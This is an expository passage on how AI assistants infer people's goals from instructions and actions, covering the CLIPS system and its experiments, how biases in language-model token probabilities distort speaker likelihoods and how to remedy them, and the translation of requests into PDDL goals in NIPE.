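CLIPS doesn't wait until one goal has won. For each action the robot could take, it computes the remaining cost under every hypothesis and averages these costs using the current weights. It picks the action with the lowest average:

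$$a^{r*} = \arg\min_{a^r} \sum_i w_i\,Q_{\pi_i}(s, a^h, a^r)$$

In the example, the robot could fetch either key first. The costs below are invented.

| First key | Cost if gem A | Cost if gem B | Cost if gem C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 9 | 11 | 7.1 |
| Blue | 11 | 8 | 5 | 9.4 |

Gem B is the most likely goal, and starting with the blue key would be slightly better for gem B. The robot fetches the red key instead because the blue key would be a much worse choice if the person wanted gem A.

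One of the researchers' problems has the same structure but higher stakes. The person asks the robot to unlock one of two red doors without saying which. CLIPS assigns a higher probability to the blue gem than to the green one. Door 2 is on the most efficient route to the blue gem, but unlocking it would put the green gem out of reach, while door 3 leads to both. The robot therefore minimizes expected cost by unlocking door 3. The researchers compared this with a simpler rule that draws one goal at random from the posterior and follows the plan for it. Under that rule, the robot unlocked door 2 about 66% of the time. The simpler rule was also less accurate overall, particularly in the household tasks described below, where 59% of the help it selected was correct, compared with 87% for the expected-cost rule.

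Minimizing expected cost does worse when the posterior is wrong. In the one gridworld problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, the person had moved inefficiently toward their actual goal. The robot minimizing expected cost confidently took the wrong actions, while the random rule sometimes helped by luck.

The calculation also assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next move, a simplification known as the Q_MDP approximation. This makes the calculation fast, but the robot assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is information, so CLIPS as tested can't ask "which door?", however uncertain it is.

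### The experiments

In the 2023 experiment by Ying and colleagues, the correlation between the model's goal posteriors and people's judgments fell from 0.96 to 0.87 when the model ignored an instruction that people had heard. Before anyone had moved, the instruction alone raised the average probability of the true goal from 0.25 to 0.64 for the model and from 0.23 to 0.51 for people. By the end of each scene, actions had raised this probability above 0.9 with or without the instruction. This suggests that instructions help most early on, when an assistant still has time to act on them.

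The 2024 version was designed to help people as well as infer their goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed 30 gridworld problems and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household. The household goals involved preparing food, setting a table or putting out drinks. In one problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A good assistant should bring three of each.

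The researchers recruited 100 participants online and showed each of them 15 gridworld problems. In each problem, participants watched the person move and then saw the instruction. They ticked every gem the person might want and every key or door the robot should deal with, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

The researchers compared CLIPS with five alternatives. Two were versions of CLIPS that used only the instruction or only the person's actions. Another two were literal listeners, which also use a language model to score commands but consider any request that is possible in the current situation, whether or not it would serve a plausible goal. They turn the chosen command into a formal goal and plan for it. When several objects fit the words, the efficient version chooses the quickest to deal with, and the naive version picks at random. The last was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts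 images.

In the gridworld results below, precision is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right keys and doors that the method chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

| Method | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Correlation with human goal judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |
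| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 |

Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. No method could reach 1, because some problems don't contain enough evidence to identify the goal. The gap between CLIPS and people in the first column is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is weak evidence that CLIPS infers goals better than people do. CLIPS has a clearer advantage over people in choosing the right help.

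In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the instruction alone and 0.25 from actions alone. The researchers didn't collect human judgments or test GPT-4V on these problems.

The comparison with the literal listeners is the most informative about the speaker model. Like CLIPS, the literal listeners use a language model to estimate P(u | c). But they don't infer which goal would have led the person to choose that command, so they can't identify which of three red keys the person needs. The instruction-only version of CLIPS, which doesn't use the person's movements, still chose the right help much more often than the literal listeners (precision of 0.90 against 0.65 for the better one). The researchers also gave the literal listeners advantages in the gridworld. They used an instruction-tuned model because it worked better for this purpose,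 and they rewrote requests such as "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" to leave only the robot's part.

The planning step also lets CLIPS do more than the person requests. In one problem, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS picks up both, while the literal listeners fetch one. The researchers deliberately included such partial requests after seeing how people communicated in exploratory studies. CLIPS assumes that the speaker mentions a random part of the plan, which suits these problems, so its scores may be higher than they would be for requests that people made spontaneously.

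The differences in plan length depend heavily on the researchers' decision to fix each method's beliefs once the instruction arrived, before the robot acted, to match what the human judges had seen. When they let the robot keep learning from the person's later movements, the actions-only version improved a great deal. In the gridworld, its precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88 and its relative plan length fell from 1.68 to 1.15. In the household, its relative plan length fell from 1.30 to 1.03, while that of CLIPS rose to 1.12 because the robot and the simulated person got stuck waiting for each other in one problem. An assistant that can keep watching will often learn the goal anyway, in which case understanding the request mainly lets it start helping sooner.

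### The comparison with GPT-4V

The comparison with GPT-4V is now dated, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a public preview from November 2023. They asked each question once, gave the model no worked examples, and showed it only the last frame of each animation, whereas people saw the whole animation.

GPT-4V's answers suggest that it had trouble reading the map. It referred to object labels that weren't there and missed which gems were behind which doors. Its written reasoning was often sensible in outline: a person who asks for a key probably wants to open a door of that color, and so probably wants something behind such a door. CLIPS avoided this difficulty because it received the map as an exact symbolic description. The researchers suggest that a language model might do much better with such a description. The low score is therefore poor evidence about how well GPT-4V could infer a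 goal from a request.

Newer models do well on at least some incomplete instructions. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested one model each from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on building instructions that omitted details. When the speaker reliably expected the listener to fill in such details from context, the models did so in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases respectively, without examples or advice on how to handle the gaps. The task had no route to plan and no locked doors, so these figures don't show how the models would score on the gem puzzles.

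Nobody can repeat the original gridworld run exactly, because it used GPT-3 Curie as the speaker and OpenAI shut down that model in January 2024. The researchers expect similar results from its replacement, davinci-002, which they had already used in the household experiments.

### How far the speaker follows the RSA model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe CLIPS as an instance of the RSA framework. Like RSA, it infers a goal by modeling what a cooperative speaker with that goal would say. Its speaker mentions useful parts of the plan and keeps requests short, because a command can contain at most K actions. But it picks at random from the things worth mentioning, whereas an RSA speaker chooses words by predicting what a listener will conclude from them. CLIPS has no literal listener, and no α to control how strongly the speaker favors utterances that a listener would understand. The researchers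 acknowledge that the procedure misses some of a pragmatic speaker's preferences between utterances.

In the earlier example of the red key and the red cup, the RSA listener heard "red" and favored the key with a probability of 0.60. A speaker who picks at random among true words would say "red" half the time for either object. A listener who assumes such a speaker would instead give the key a probability of 0.50, the same as the literal listener.

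CLIPS can still infer more than the literal meaning of a request, using the person's plan and the number of commands they could have given. If the person asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, their movements and the layout of the doors can show which one they need. In the gem example, the request for the red key favored gem A over gem B because a speaker who wanted gem B divided their probability among three commands. This resembles RSA's comparison with alternatives, but CLIPS only counts the alternatives, regardless of how informative each one is. The command {red, blue} would have identified gem B with certainty, but the CLIPS speaker is no more likely to choose it than either of the other two.

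We can rework the gem example for other speakers, using the same invented numbers from the language model. The 2023 system always included every salient action in the request, so a person who wanted gem B would ask for both keys. An RSA speaker without costs would compare how well each command identifies the goal. For gem B, {red, blue} has a literal-listener probability of 1, and the other two commands have 0.5 each.

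| Speaker | Chance of the command {red} if the goal is gem B | Gem A after the request | Gem A after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 system, every salient action | 0 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS, random subset | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| RSA, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| RSA, α = 4 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

After the step, gem A is the most likely goal under every speaker except the one in CLIPS. The 2023 system interprets an incomplete request almost as if it were complete, and then gives too little weight to the person's movements. CLIPS corrects this by modeling people as likely to leave things out. The RSA speakers fall in between, and which of them is most accurate depends on whether people who need two keys usually mention both. The CLIPS experiments leave this question open because they didn't test a listener-aware speaker.

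Ying and colleagues called their 2023 speaker model "somewhat heuristic", because they had decided by hand what was worth mentioning, and "overly rational", because it described only the most efficient plan and never left anything out. They suggested a speaker that would consider which plans the listener might expect and mention the actions most specific to the real one. CLIPS addressed the second problem by allowing omissions and by basing requests on plans that aren't perfectly efficient, but the speaker they suggested remained a proposal.

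Actions raise the same issue. Suppose that two moves are equally good for the person's goal, but one of them would also make sense for other goals. The Boltzmann rule gives them equal probability, but a person who knows that the robot is watching might deliberately choose the more revealing one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a class of assistance problems in which standard inference, which assumes that people only carry out the task, can't fully identify the goal. If the person acts to inform the robot and the robot interprets the action accordingly, one step is enough. They demonstrated this on a simple block-building task, and the result depends on people choosing their actions in this way. CLIPS gives up that extra information but doesn't require people to be so deliberate.

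### What the researchers set by hand

The language model removed the need for a lexicon and for a list of English utterances. Several other lists remained.

The researchers decided which actions and object properties were salient. In the gridworld, they chose picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors, along with the colors of the objects. In the household, they chose grabbing items, along with the type of item. They note that a program could learn this instead, for example by estimating which actions are most specific to a goal.

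They also had the program enumerate the commands. It formed every combination of up to three salient actions in the gridworld and up to four in the household, then applied hand-written rules to discard unlikely ones, such as a request that described only the speaker's own actions. The language model then scored the utterance against each remaining command. This is manageable for short plans, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten salient actions give 175 combinations of up to three, and 20 give 6,195 combinations of up to four, before pruning.

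The goals also came from a list, with 4 in the gridworld and either 6 or 12 in each household scenario. A person who wanted something not on the list would have caused the same silent error as the red scissors in the drawer. The researchers also set the action costs and part of the planning by hand. In the household scenarios, the general search program was either too slow or too unstable, so they replaced it with a formula that counts the remaining items and trips.

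### Plans for larger problems

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing full enumeration with sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a limited sample of hypotheses, reweights them as evidence arrives and concentrates on the ones that still fit. A language model could suggest commands for the sample by translating the utterance into the formal notation, with a grammar to prevent invalid output. The program would then correct the weights, because the language model is more likely to suggest some commands than others. If the correction works, a poor suggestion wastes time but doesn't bias the posterior.

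A related method has inferred goals successfully from actions alone. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) used a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. The program proposes words that fit the letters stacked so far and discards those that would make the person's moves irrational. Zhi-Xuan (2024) reports in *Research Statement* that it matches the accuracy of exact inference over as many as 800 goals and takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action. The figure of 800 goals doesn't carry over to CLIPS, because no one speaks in this game and every block gives an unusually good clue as part of the answer.

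Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, presents CLIPS as a combination of language models with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), an earlier program that infers goals from actions while the person is still moving. SIPS assumes that people plan only a limited distance ahead, which saves computation and lets it recognize a goal even when the person is pursuing it badly. SIPS is the part of CLIPS that scales to hundreds of goals. The thesis also covers using CLIPS to infer the shared intentions of several communicating agents, the problem that the 2023 system addressed from an observer's position. It also describes programming tools for combining language models with sequential Monte Carlo, which the larger version of CLIPS would need. According to the thesis, CLIPS is much more reliable than language models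 on their own. In the 2024 experiments, the GPT-4V preview was the only language model that worked on its own.

The remaining proposals concern the robot's inability to ask questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over possible future beliefs, so that the robot can weigh the drawbacks of asking a question against the mistakes that the answer would prevent. In the gem example, a question about the blue key might be worth a short delay. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents a different system that asks only when the expected information is worth the interruption. In its cooking example, the robot has worked out that the person is making pasta but can't tell which dish, so it asks whether they want red or white sauce.

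*Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025) proposes adding such questions to CLIPS and building a web-browsing assistant on top of it. Unlike the gridworld, the web doesn't come with a complete set of rules, so the proposal includes a new formal language for describing websites in enough detail for a planner to use. Software would later write some of those descriptions automatically.

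## How token probabilities distort the speaker's likelihood

CLIPS uses a language model's probability for a sentence as the probability that a person with a given plan would say it. The two probabilities can be far apart. The error harms the inference mainly when it differs between goals.

### What cancels

A listener hears one sentence and compares how likely it would be under each goal. Suppose the language model gives any sentence containing "fetch" a tenth of the probability it should have. The mistake shrinks the likelihood for the key and the likelihood for the cup by the same factor, so the posterior stays the same. More generally, if the score splits into two parts,

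$$P(u \mid g) = r(u)\,f(u,g)$$

then r(u), which doesn't depend on the goal, drops out of the posterior. Most of the effect of a sentence's length and of how common its words are belongs to r(u).

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with questions about cause and effect. In the usual version, the model reads "The bar closed because" and scores different endings. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, making the first roughly 55 times as probable, although the two answers are equally good. The researchers then reversed the questions, so that the model read one of the times first and scored the ending that the bar closed. GPT-3 gave that ending a log probability of about −12 after either time.

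The reversed version has the same structure as goal inference, with several contexts and one fixed sentence. The researchers compared three scoring rules, two of which adjust for length or for how common an answer is. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy ranged from 82.8% to 89.2% across the rules on the usual version, but was 83.6% under all three on the reversed version.

Length and frequency matter again when different strings are compared, as when an assistant chooses what to say, an RSA speaker weighs alternatives, or a language model reads a request and scores "the red key" against "the cup" as answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that popular wrong answers drew models away from the right one in multiple-choice tests, whether the researchers scored only the answer's letter or its full text.

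### Probability split among paraphrases

A language model divides its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the model chooses what he should use from options that include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model may give baths a high total probability but put most of it on "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Puddle" can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

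Their correction divides an option's probability by its probability after a generic opening, such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of commonsense questions.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the competition could change an answer. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 remains for every other string. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45. Competition therefore can't change the answer when the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two. They also found that the correction helped when the prompt didn't list the options, but generally lowered the accuracy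 of the strongest instruction-tuned models, which do best when the prompt lists them.

Fixing the sentence removes the competition between answers, but Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it introduces competition between questions. If an answer fits many questions, each question has a low probability given that answer. Similarly, if people can express a goal in many ways, each phrasing has a low probability given that goal.

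Dividing probability among many phrasings is correct if people vary their phrasing that much, but it causes errors if the model's phrasing varies more or less than theirs. Suppose, with invented figures, that people say "Can you get it?" equally often whether they want the key or the cup. If the model has learned one standard way to ask for a key and four equally common ways to ask for a cup, it might give the sentence a probability of 0.02 for the key and 0.005 for the cup. The listener would then treat the sentence as four-to-one evidence for the key, when it is not evidence for either goal.

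### Word overlap

Language models tend to reuse words from their prompts. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this on exam questions. Listing the answer options in the prompt, without the question, raised the total probability of those options from 0% to 67% on average, while accuracy changed by only 6 points. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and total probability by 3.

The effect doesn't cancel between goals, because it depends on which words describe each one. Suppose one prompt describes a person who wants "the red key" and another describes a person who wants "the crimson cup". The person says "Pass the red one", which fits both objects. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 after the first description and 0.2 after the second, the listener favors the key by three to one because the researcher wrote "red" in one prompt and "crimson" in the other. Describing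 all goals in the same vocabulary reduces the problem. CLIPS does this to some extent, since its commands use one formal notation and one word for each color.

A detailed description of the goal can also make the simulated speaker too predictable. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained language models to write as users of an AI assistant. When they gave a model a complete description of the user's goal, it mostly repeated the description. They therefore used short summaries of the overall aim, and found that real users' messages shared very few words with these summaries. A model that assigns high probability to messages that repeat the goal description will underestimate the probability of many ordinary requests.

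### Prompts, scoring methods and tokens

The wording of the rest of the prompt also affects the results. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 prompts that asked GPT-3 to classify text as positive or negative. The largest model's accuracy averaged 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across prompts. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have concluded that the model was excellent or that it was little better than guessing.

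*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of getting an answer from the same model, using short stories that tested seven kinds of understanding, including irony, metaphor and indirect requests. The methods included scoring the full text of each option, scoring only its label (such as "A"), letting the model write its own answer, and asking it to rate each option from 1 to 5.

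Scoring labels worked best for three of the four models, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did best when it wrote its own answers. For an older GPT-3 model, the best method depended on the kind of understanding being tested. The choice of method seemed to matter less for the better models, so current ones may be less sensitive to it, but the study is too old to confirm that.

Researchers often divide a string's log probability by its number of tokens, n, to avoid penalizing long options. For a fixed sentence, this raises the likelihood to the power 1/n. The order of the goals by likelihood stays the same, but the posterior becomes flatter, especially for long sentences, because even a detailed explanation counts only as much as its average token.

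Tokenization, the way a model splits text into tokens, has a smaller effect here. Rare words usually need more tokens, which affects comparisons between different sentences, but a fixed sentence is split the same way for every goal as long as all the prompts end with the same characters. Tokenization can still affect the calculation in models that fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token. Tsvilodub and colleagues got worse results from one such model when they hid single pieces of a word than when they hid whole words, probably because the model could guess the hidden piece from the visible ones.

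### Assistants as models of users

Naous and colleagues measured how well various models, including ones trained as assistants, predicted real users' messages. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. They tested each model with and without a summary of the user's aim.

The results below are for conversations from a source that the researchers did not use in training. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average increase in log probability per token from adding the aim, in nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so an increase of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

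| Model | Perplexity without the aim | Perplexity with the aim | Gain per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 84.00 | 53.54 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 35.02 | 20.80 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 89.98 | 40.86 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.25 | 36.29 | 0.10 |
| UserLM-1b, trained on users | 18.58 | 10.33 | 0.59 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on users | 14.92 | 7.42 | 0.70 |

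The instruction-tuned models predicted users better than the base models, which is surprising if base models are supposed to be the more natural choice. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had optimized the instruction-tuned models' prompts for this purpose.

The last column is more relevant to goal inference, because being generally unfamiliar with how users write affects a model's likelihoods for every goal alike. Adding the user's aim to the prompt helped the 8B base model most and its instruction-tuned counterpart least. This is weak evidence for choosing base models, because the 1B models don't show the same pattern and the column compares the true aim with no aim, rather than with a competing one. The evidence for training on users' messages is stronger, and Naous and colleagues got lower perplexity when they started that training from a base model.

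Instruction-tuned models also write a narrower range of requests than people do. On a measure of variety in the wording of opening messages, real users scored 94%, UserLM-8b scored 95% and GPT-4o, playing a user, scored 74%. An instruction-tuned model can therefore assign a tiny probability to a curt or oddly phrased request under every goal. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that language models are generally poorly calibrated for very unlikely tokens, so the ratio between two tiny probabilities may mean little.

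A larger study suggests that these differences matter in practice. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants by having them talk to simulated users. One simulator was an instruction-tuned model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on human messages. In tests with 283 people, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator beat the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement, while the assistant trained with the further-trained simulator beat it 58% of the time.

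Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator didn't help, and giving it varied personalities closed only part of the gap. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also found that profiles of individual users made simulators more realistic but left out some features of how those people wrote. These studies measured how useful or realistic the simulators were, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate the simulators' probabilities were.

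### How small errors become overconfidence

A small bias in each token's log probability adds up over a sentence. Suppose each of ten tokens favors the key over the cup by 0.5 nats, a ratio of only 1.65 to 1. The total is 5 nats, a ratio of e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

Such odds can be right, since ten tokens can contain a lot of real information. But if the 0.5 nats come from word overlap or an unfamiliar style, the listener counts the same mistake as ten pieces of evidence.

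A common remedy is tempering, which raises the utterance likelihood to a power τ between 0 and 1:

$$P(g \mid u, a_{1:T}) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid g)^{\tau}\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

With τ = 0.2, the 5 nats become 1 nat, and the odds fall to 2.7 to 1.

The difference matters most when words and actions disagree. In the earlier room, the cup was three steps to the left and the red key three steps to the right. With β = 1, each step to the left multiplies the odds in favor of the cup by 7.4 (2 nats). If both objects are equally likely to be the goal beforehand and the person walks left after speaking, the odds change as follows.

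| Evidence so far | Odds with τ = 1 | Odds with τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 148 to 1 for the key | 2.7 to 1 for the key |
| One step left | 20 to 1 for the key | 2.7 to 1 for the cup |
| Two steps left | 2.7 to 1 for the key | 20 to 1 for the cup |
| Three steps left | 2.7 to 1 for the cup | 148 to 1 for the cup |

Without tempering, the listener favors the key until the person reaches the cup. With β = 0.5, each step provides only 1 nat of evidence, and the listener still favors the key by 7.4 to 1 when the person is standing at the cup. An overconfident likelihood therefore makes people's actions much less useful for inferring their goals.

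### How CLIPS handled the problem

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models for the CLIPS speaker to avoid this kind of overconfidence, but they used an instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002, for the literal listener in the gridworld. This listener had to choose among more commands, and the tuned model put more probability on the ones that seemed right. A narrow distribution helps a listener that uses only the words, but it can hurt one that also uses the person's actions.

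OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 before the household experiments, so the researchers imitated it with the base model davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.5. This setting squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. This widens the gaps between probabilities, which is the opposite of what tempering with τ = 0.2 does. Before rescaling, squaring would turn odds of 148 to 1 into about 22,000 to 1.

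CLIPS is partly protected from a sharp language model because it sums over the commands that could have produced a sentence. In the earlier example, a person who wanted gem A could only ask for the red key, and a person who wanted gem B would ask for it a third of the time. However sharp the language model becomes, that shared command can't favor gem A over gem B by more than three to one. A person who wanted gem C would never ask for the red key, so the odds against gem C have no such limit. Squaring the invented probabilities leaves the odds of gem A over gem B at about three to one, but raises the odds of gem A over gem C from 100 to 1 to 10,000 to 1.

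Another design choice makes overconfidence more harmful. When choosing how to help, CLIPS ignored hypotheses with a weight below 0.02 to save computation. If two hypotheses have odds of 148 to 1, the weaker one has a weight of 0.007, so the robot would choose its action without considering it.

The main experiments used one speaker model in each domain, so they don't show how much using a base model helped. Curie is no longer available, so nobody can measure this on the original gridworld system. A replacement model may identify the same goals but produce different odds, which can change how much weight the robot gives a request relative to the person's movements.

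### Comparing the remedies

Tempering is the simplest remedy, but it weakens good evidence along with bad. In an earlier example, "Pass the red key" correctly favored the key over the cup by 90 to 1. Tempering with τ = 0.2 reduces that ratio to 2.5 to 1. Tempering also can't correct a likelihood that favors the wrong goal, because it leaves the goals in the same order.

*Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* gives another reason to doubt that sharpness is the only problem. It compared an instruction-tuned Llama model's scores for different descriptions of an object with those of an RSA speaker. The average correlation was 0.74 for the rankings of the descriptions but only 0.30 for the scores themselves. Varying α from 0.2 to 3 didn't bring the two sets of scores into close agreement.

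A probability floor limits how strongly a sentence can count against a goal. One version mixes in the sentence's probability under a prompt that doesn't mention any goal:

$$P'(u \mid g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(u \mid g) + \varepsilon\,P(u)$$

The second term allows for people who say something unrelated to the goals on the list. Suppose a sentence has a probability of 0.0148 if the goal is the key, 0.0001 if it is the cup and 0.005 without a goal. With ε = 0.1, the odds favoring the key over the cup drop from 148:1 to 23:1. A fixed floor, such as one in a million, would work less well because most long sentences would fall below it under every goal and stop counting as evidence.

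The best values of τ and ε depend on the language model and the people using the assistant. Researchers can collect requests from people whose goals they know, then choose values for which goals given a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Training the speaker on human messages can correct other errors as well as its confidence, but it requires more data, and the data must match the setting. For example, Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on conversations with ChatGPT, and people may talk differently to a robot in their kitchen.

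Sampling addresses the problem of paraphrases. A program generates many requests for each goal, groups those that mean the same thing, and counts how often each group appears. This method doesn't need access to token probabilities, but Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that the grouping is noisy. Estimating the probability of rare requests also takes many samples, since a sentence with a probability of 0.0002 appears about once in 5,000. Sampling also doesn't correct a model that writes an unnaturally narrow range of requests.

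Asking the model for a verbal judgment is easier still. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), for example, described a speaker's situation and asked models which sentences that speaker could say. The answers show which sentences are acceptable, but Bayes' rule requires how often people say them. "Kindly convey the red key to me" is acceptable, but few people would say it. Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend against using numerical ratings instead, because the ratings took more computation without clearly improving accuracy or agreement with people.

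For a goal-inference system like CLIPS, the most practical choice is probably a speaker model given examples of human requests, with τ fitted to requests whose goals are known. Adding a floor is useful when people may want something that isn't on the list.

### Which models expose token probabilities

All of these remedies except sampling and verbal judgments need the probability of a sentence the person has already said. Anyone running an open-weight model, one with downloadable parameters, can calculate that probability directly. Current examples include the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

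The developer of a closed model decides which probabilities researchers can see. An interface that returns probabilities only for the text the model generates isn't enough, because the model may never generate the person's exact words. Access can also end, as it did for CLIPS and for two of the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested. Researchers who download an open-weight model can keep using the same version to reproduce their results.

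## Translating sentences into formal goals

CLIPS uses its language model to go from a command to a sentence. A language model can also work in the opposite direction, translating a sentence into a goal specification for a planner or an inference program to use. This requires neither token probabilities nor a list of commands prepared in advance, so developers can use almost any model. But the planner receives only the translation, so it can't correct a mistranslation or account for a second meaning of the sentence.

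### One request, step by step

Most planners that reason with explicit rules accept goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the possible actions, including what each one requires and what it changes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

The literal listeners that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared with CLIPS turned commands into PDDL goals, and their notation shows how such a translation works. Suppose a person tells the robot, "Hand me a blue key." The corresponding command is

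`(handover robot human ?key1) where (iscolor ?key1 blue)`

The question mark indicates a variable. Here ?key1 can stand for any object of the type "key", provided that it is blue. A program then looks up what a handover achieves, adds the color condition and produces the goal:

```
(exists (?key1 - key)
  (and (pickedup-by robot ?key1)
       (has human ?key1)
       (iscolor ?key1 blue)))
```

In English, there must be some blue key that the robot has picked up and the human now has.

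The formula doesn't specify which blue key. If the room has three, a planner that minimizes time will choose the one that is quickest to deliver, whether or not it is the one the person needs. "Hand me *the* blue key" is translated into the same formula, even though it suggests that the speaker has a particular key in mind. The formula also puts no constraints on other objects, so the robot could use up the only red key to reach a blue one, even if the person needs the red key next.

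In other ways, the formula is too specific. It requires the robot to pick up the key, so the goal remains unmet if the person picks up a blue key on the way. It also represents the request as the whole goal, although the person presumably wants the key in order to open a door and reach the gem behind it.

### Translating a whole situation

A planner also needs to know the layout and the rules, which the CLIPS researchers wrote by hand. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed translating language into probabilistic programs, which can also represent the layout and rules. A probabilistic program makes random choices, so each run produces one possible situation. Their programs combine a model of the world, evidence about a particular case, and a query. A simple way to answer the query is to run the program many times, keep the runs that match the evidence,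 and count how often each answer occurs.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, applied this approach to goal inference. Their scenarios describe a game show in which a player named Alice tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, sometimes through locked doors. GPT-3.5 translates three kinds of sentences:

- Descriptions of the layout, such as "The bronze trophy is behind a red door", become conditions on the map. Another program then generates a grid map that meets them.
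- Rules, such as which keys open which doors, become PDDL action definitions.
- Reports of what Alice did become evidence. "Alice picks up a red key" becomes a condition that she has some red key, and "Alice walks three steps east" becomes a sequence of moves.

Each prompt contained two or three examples of sentences paired with code. The researchers discarded translations that didn't parse or run.

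The rest of the method is inverse planning with the Boltzmann rule. The prior favors trophies that are easier to reach, with P(g) proportional to 1/C(g), where C(g) is the cost of the shortest plan for reaching trophy g.

In one scenario, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south, and the bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. This calculation assumes that β = 1 and that she can only move in the four compass directions. The prior is 0.48 for gold, 0.32 for silver and 0.19 for bronze. Her first three steps are equally likely whether she wants silver or bronze, and they nearly rule out gold, so the probabilities become 0.62 for silver and 0.37 for bronze. Her fourth step, past the silver trophy, has a probability of 0.71 if she wants the bronze but only 0.25 if she wants the silver, because she has already reached the silver and every direction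 leads away from it. The posterior becomes 0.63 for bronze and 0.37 for silver. People and NIPE both favored bronze in this scenario, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored silver when they answered on their own.

The researchers wrote 18 scenarios of four types. They asked 46 people to rate how likely each trophy was, from 1 to 7, and excluded six who often disagreed with the majority. The language models received the same instructions.

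| Method | Correlation with human ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| NIPE, with GPT-3.5 as translator | 0.927 | 0.877 to 0.953 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.658 | 0.403 to 0.790 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.100 | −0.145 to 0.361 |

GPT-3.5 did very poorly alone but was good enough as a translator. GPT-4 did well when any key opened any door or when colors had to match, but its correlation was close to zero when a key opened only doors of a *different* color. In one such scenario, the gold and silver trophies were behind a yellow door, the bronze was behind a red door, and Alice picked up a yellow key. GPT-4 rated gold and silver 6 out of 7 and bronze 1, as if colors had to match.

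The comparison favors NIPE somewhat. Its translator saw worked examples from the same game, while the models that answered alone saw none. The researchers also didn't try prompts that ask a model to reason step by step. The GPT-4 version they tested dates from March 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

NIPE also differs from CLIPS in that its language comes from a narrator describing Alice's situation. It treats the narrator's sentences as facts and has no utterance likelihood, so it doesn't model why the speaker chose these words over others. An assistant that used this method on Alice's own requests would take them literally, although it could still learn from her movements.

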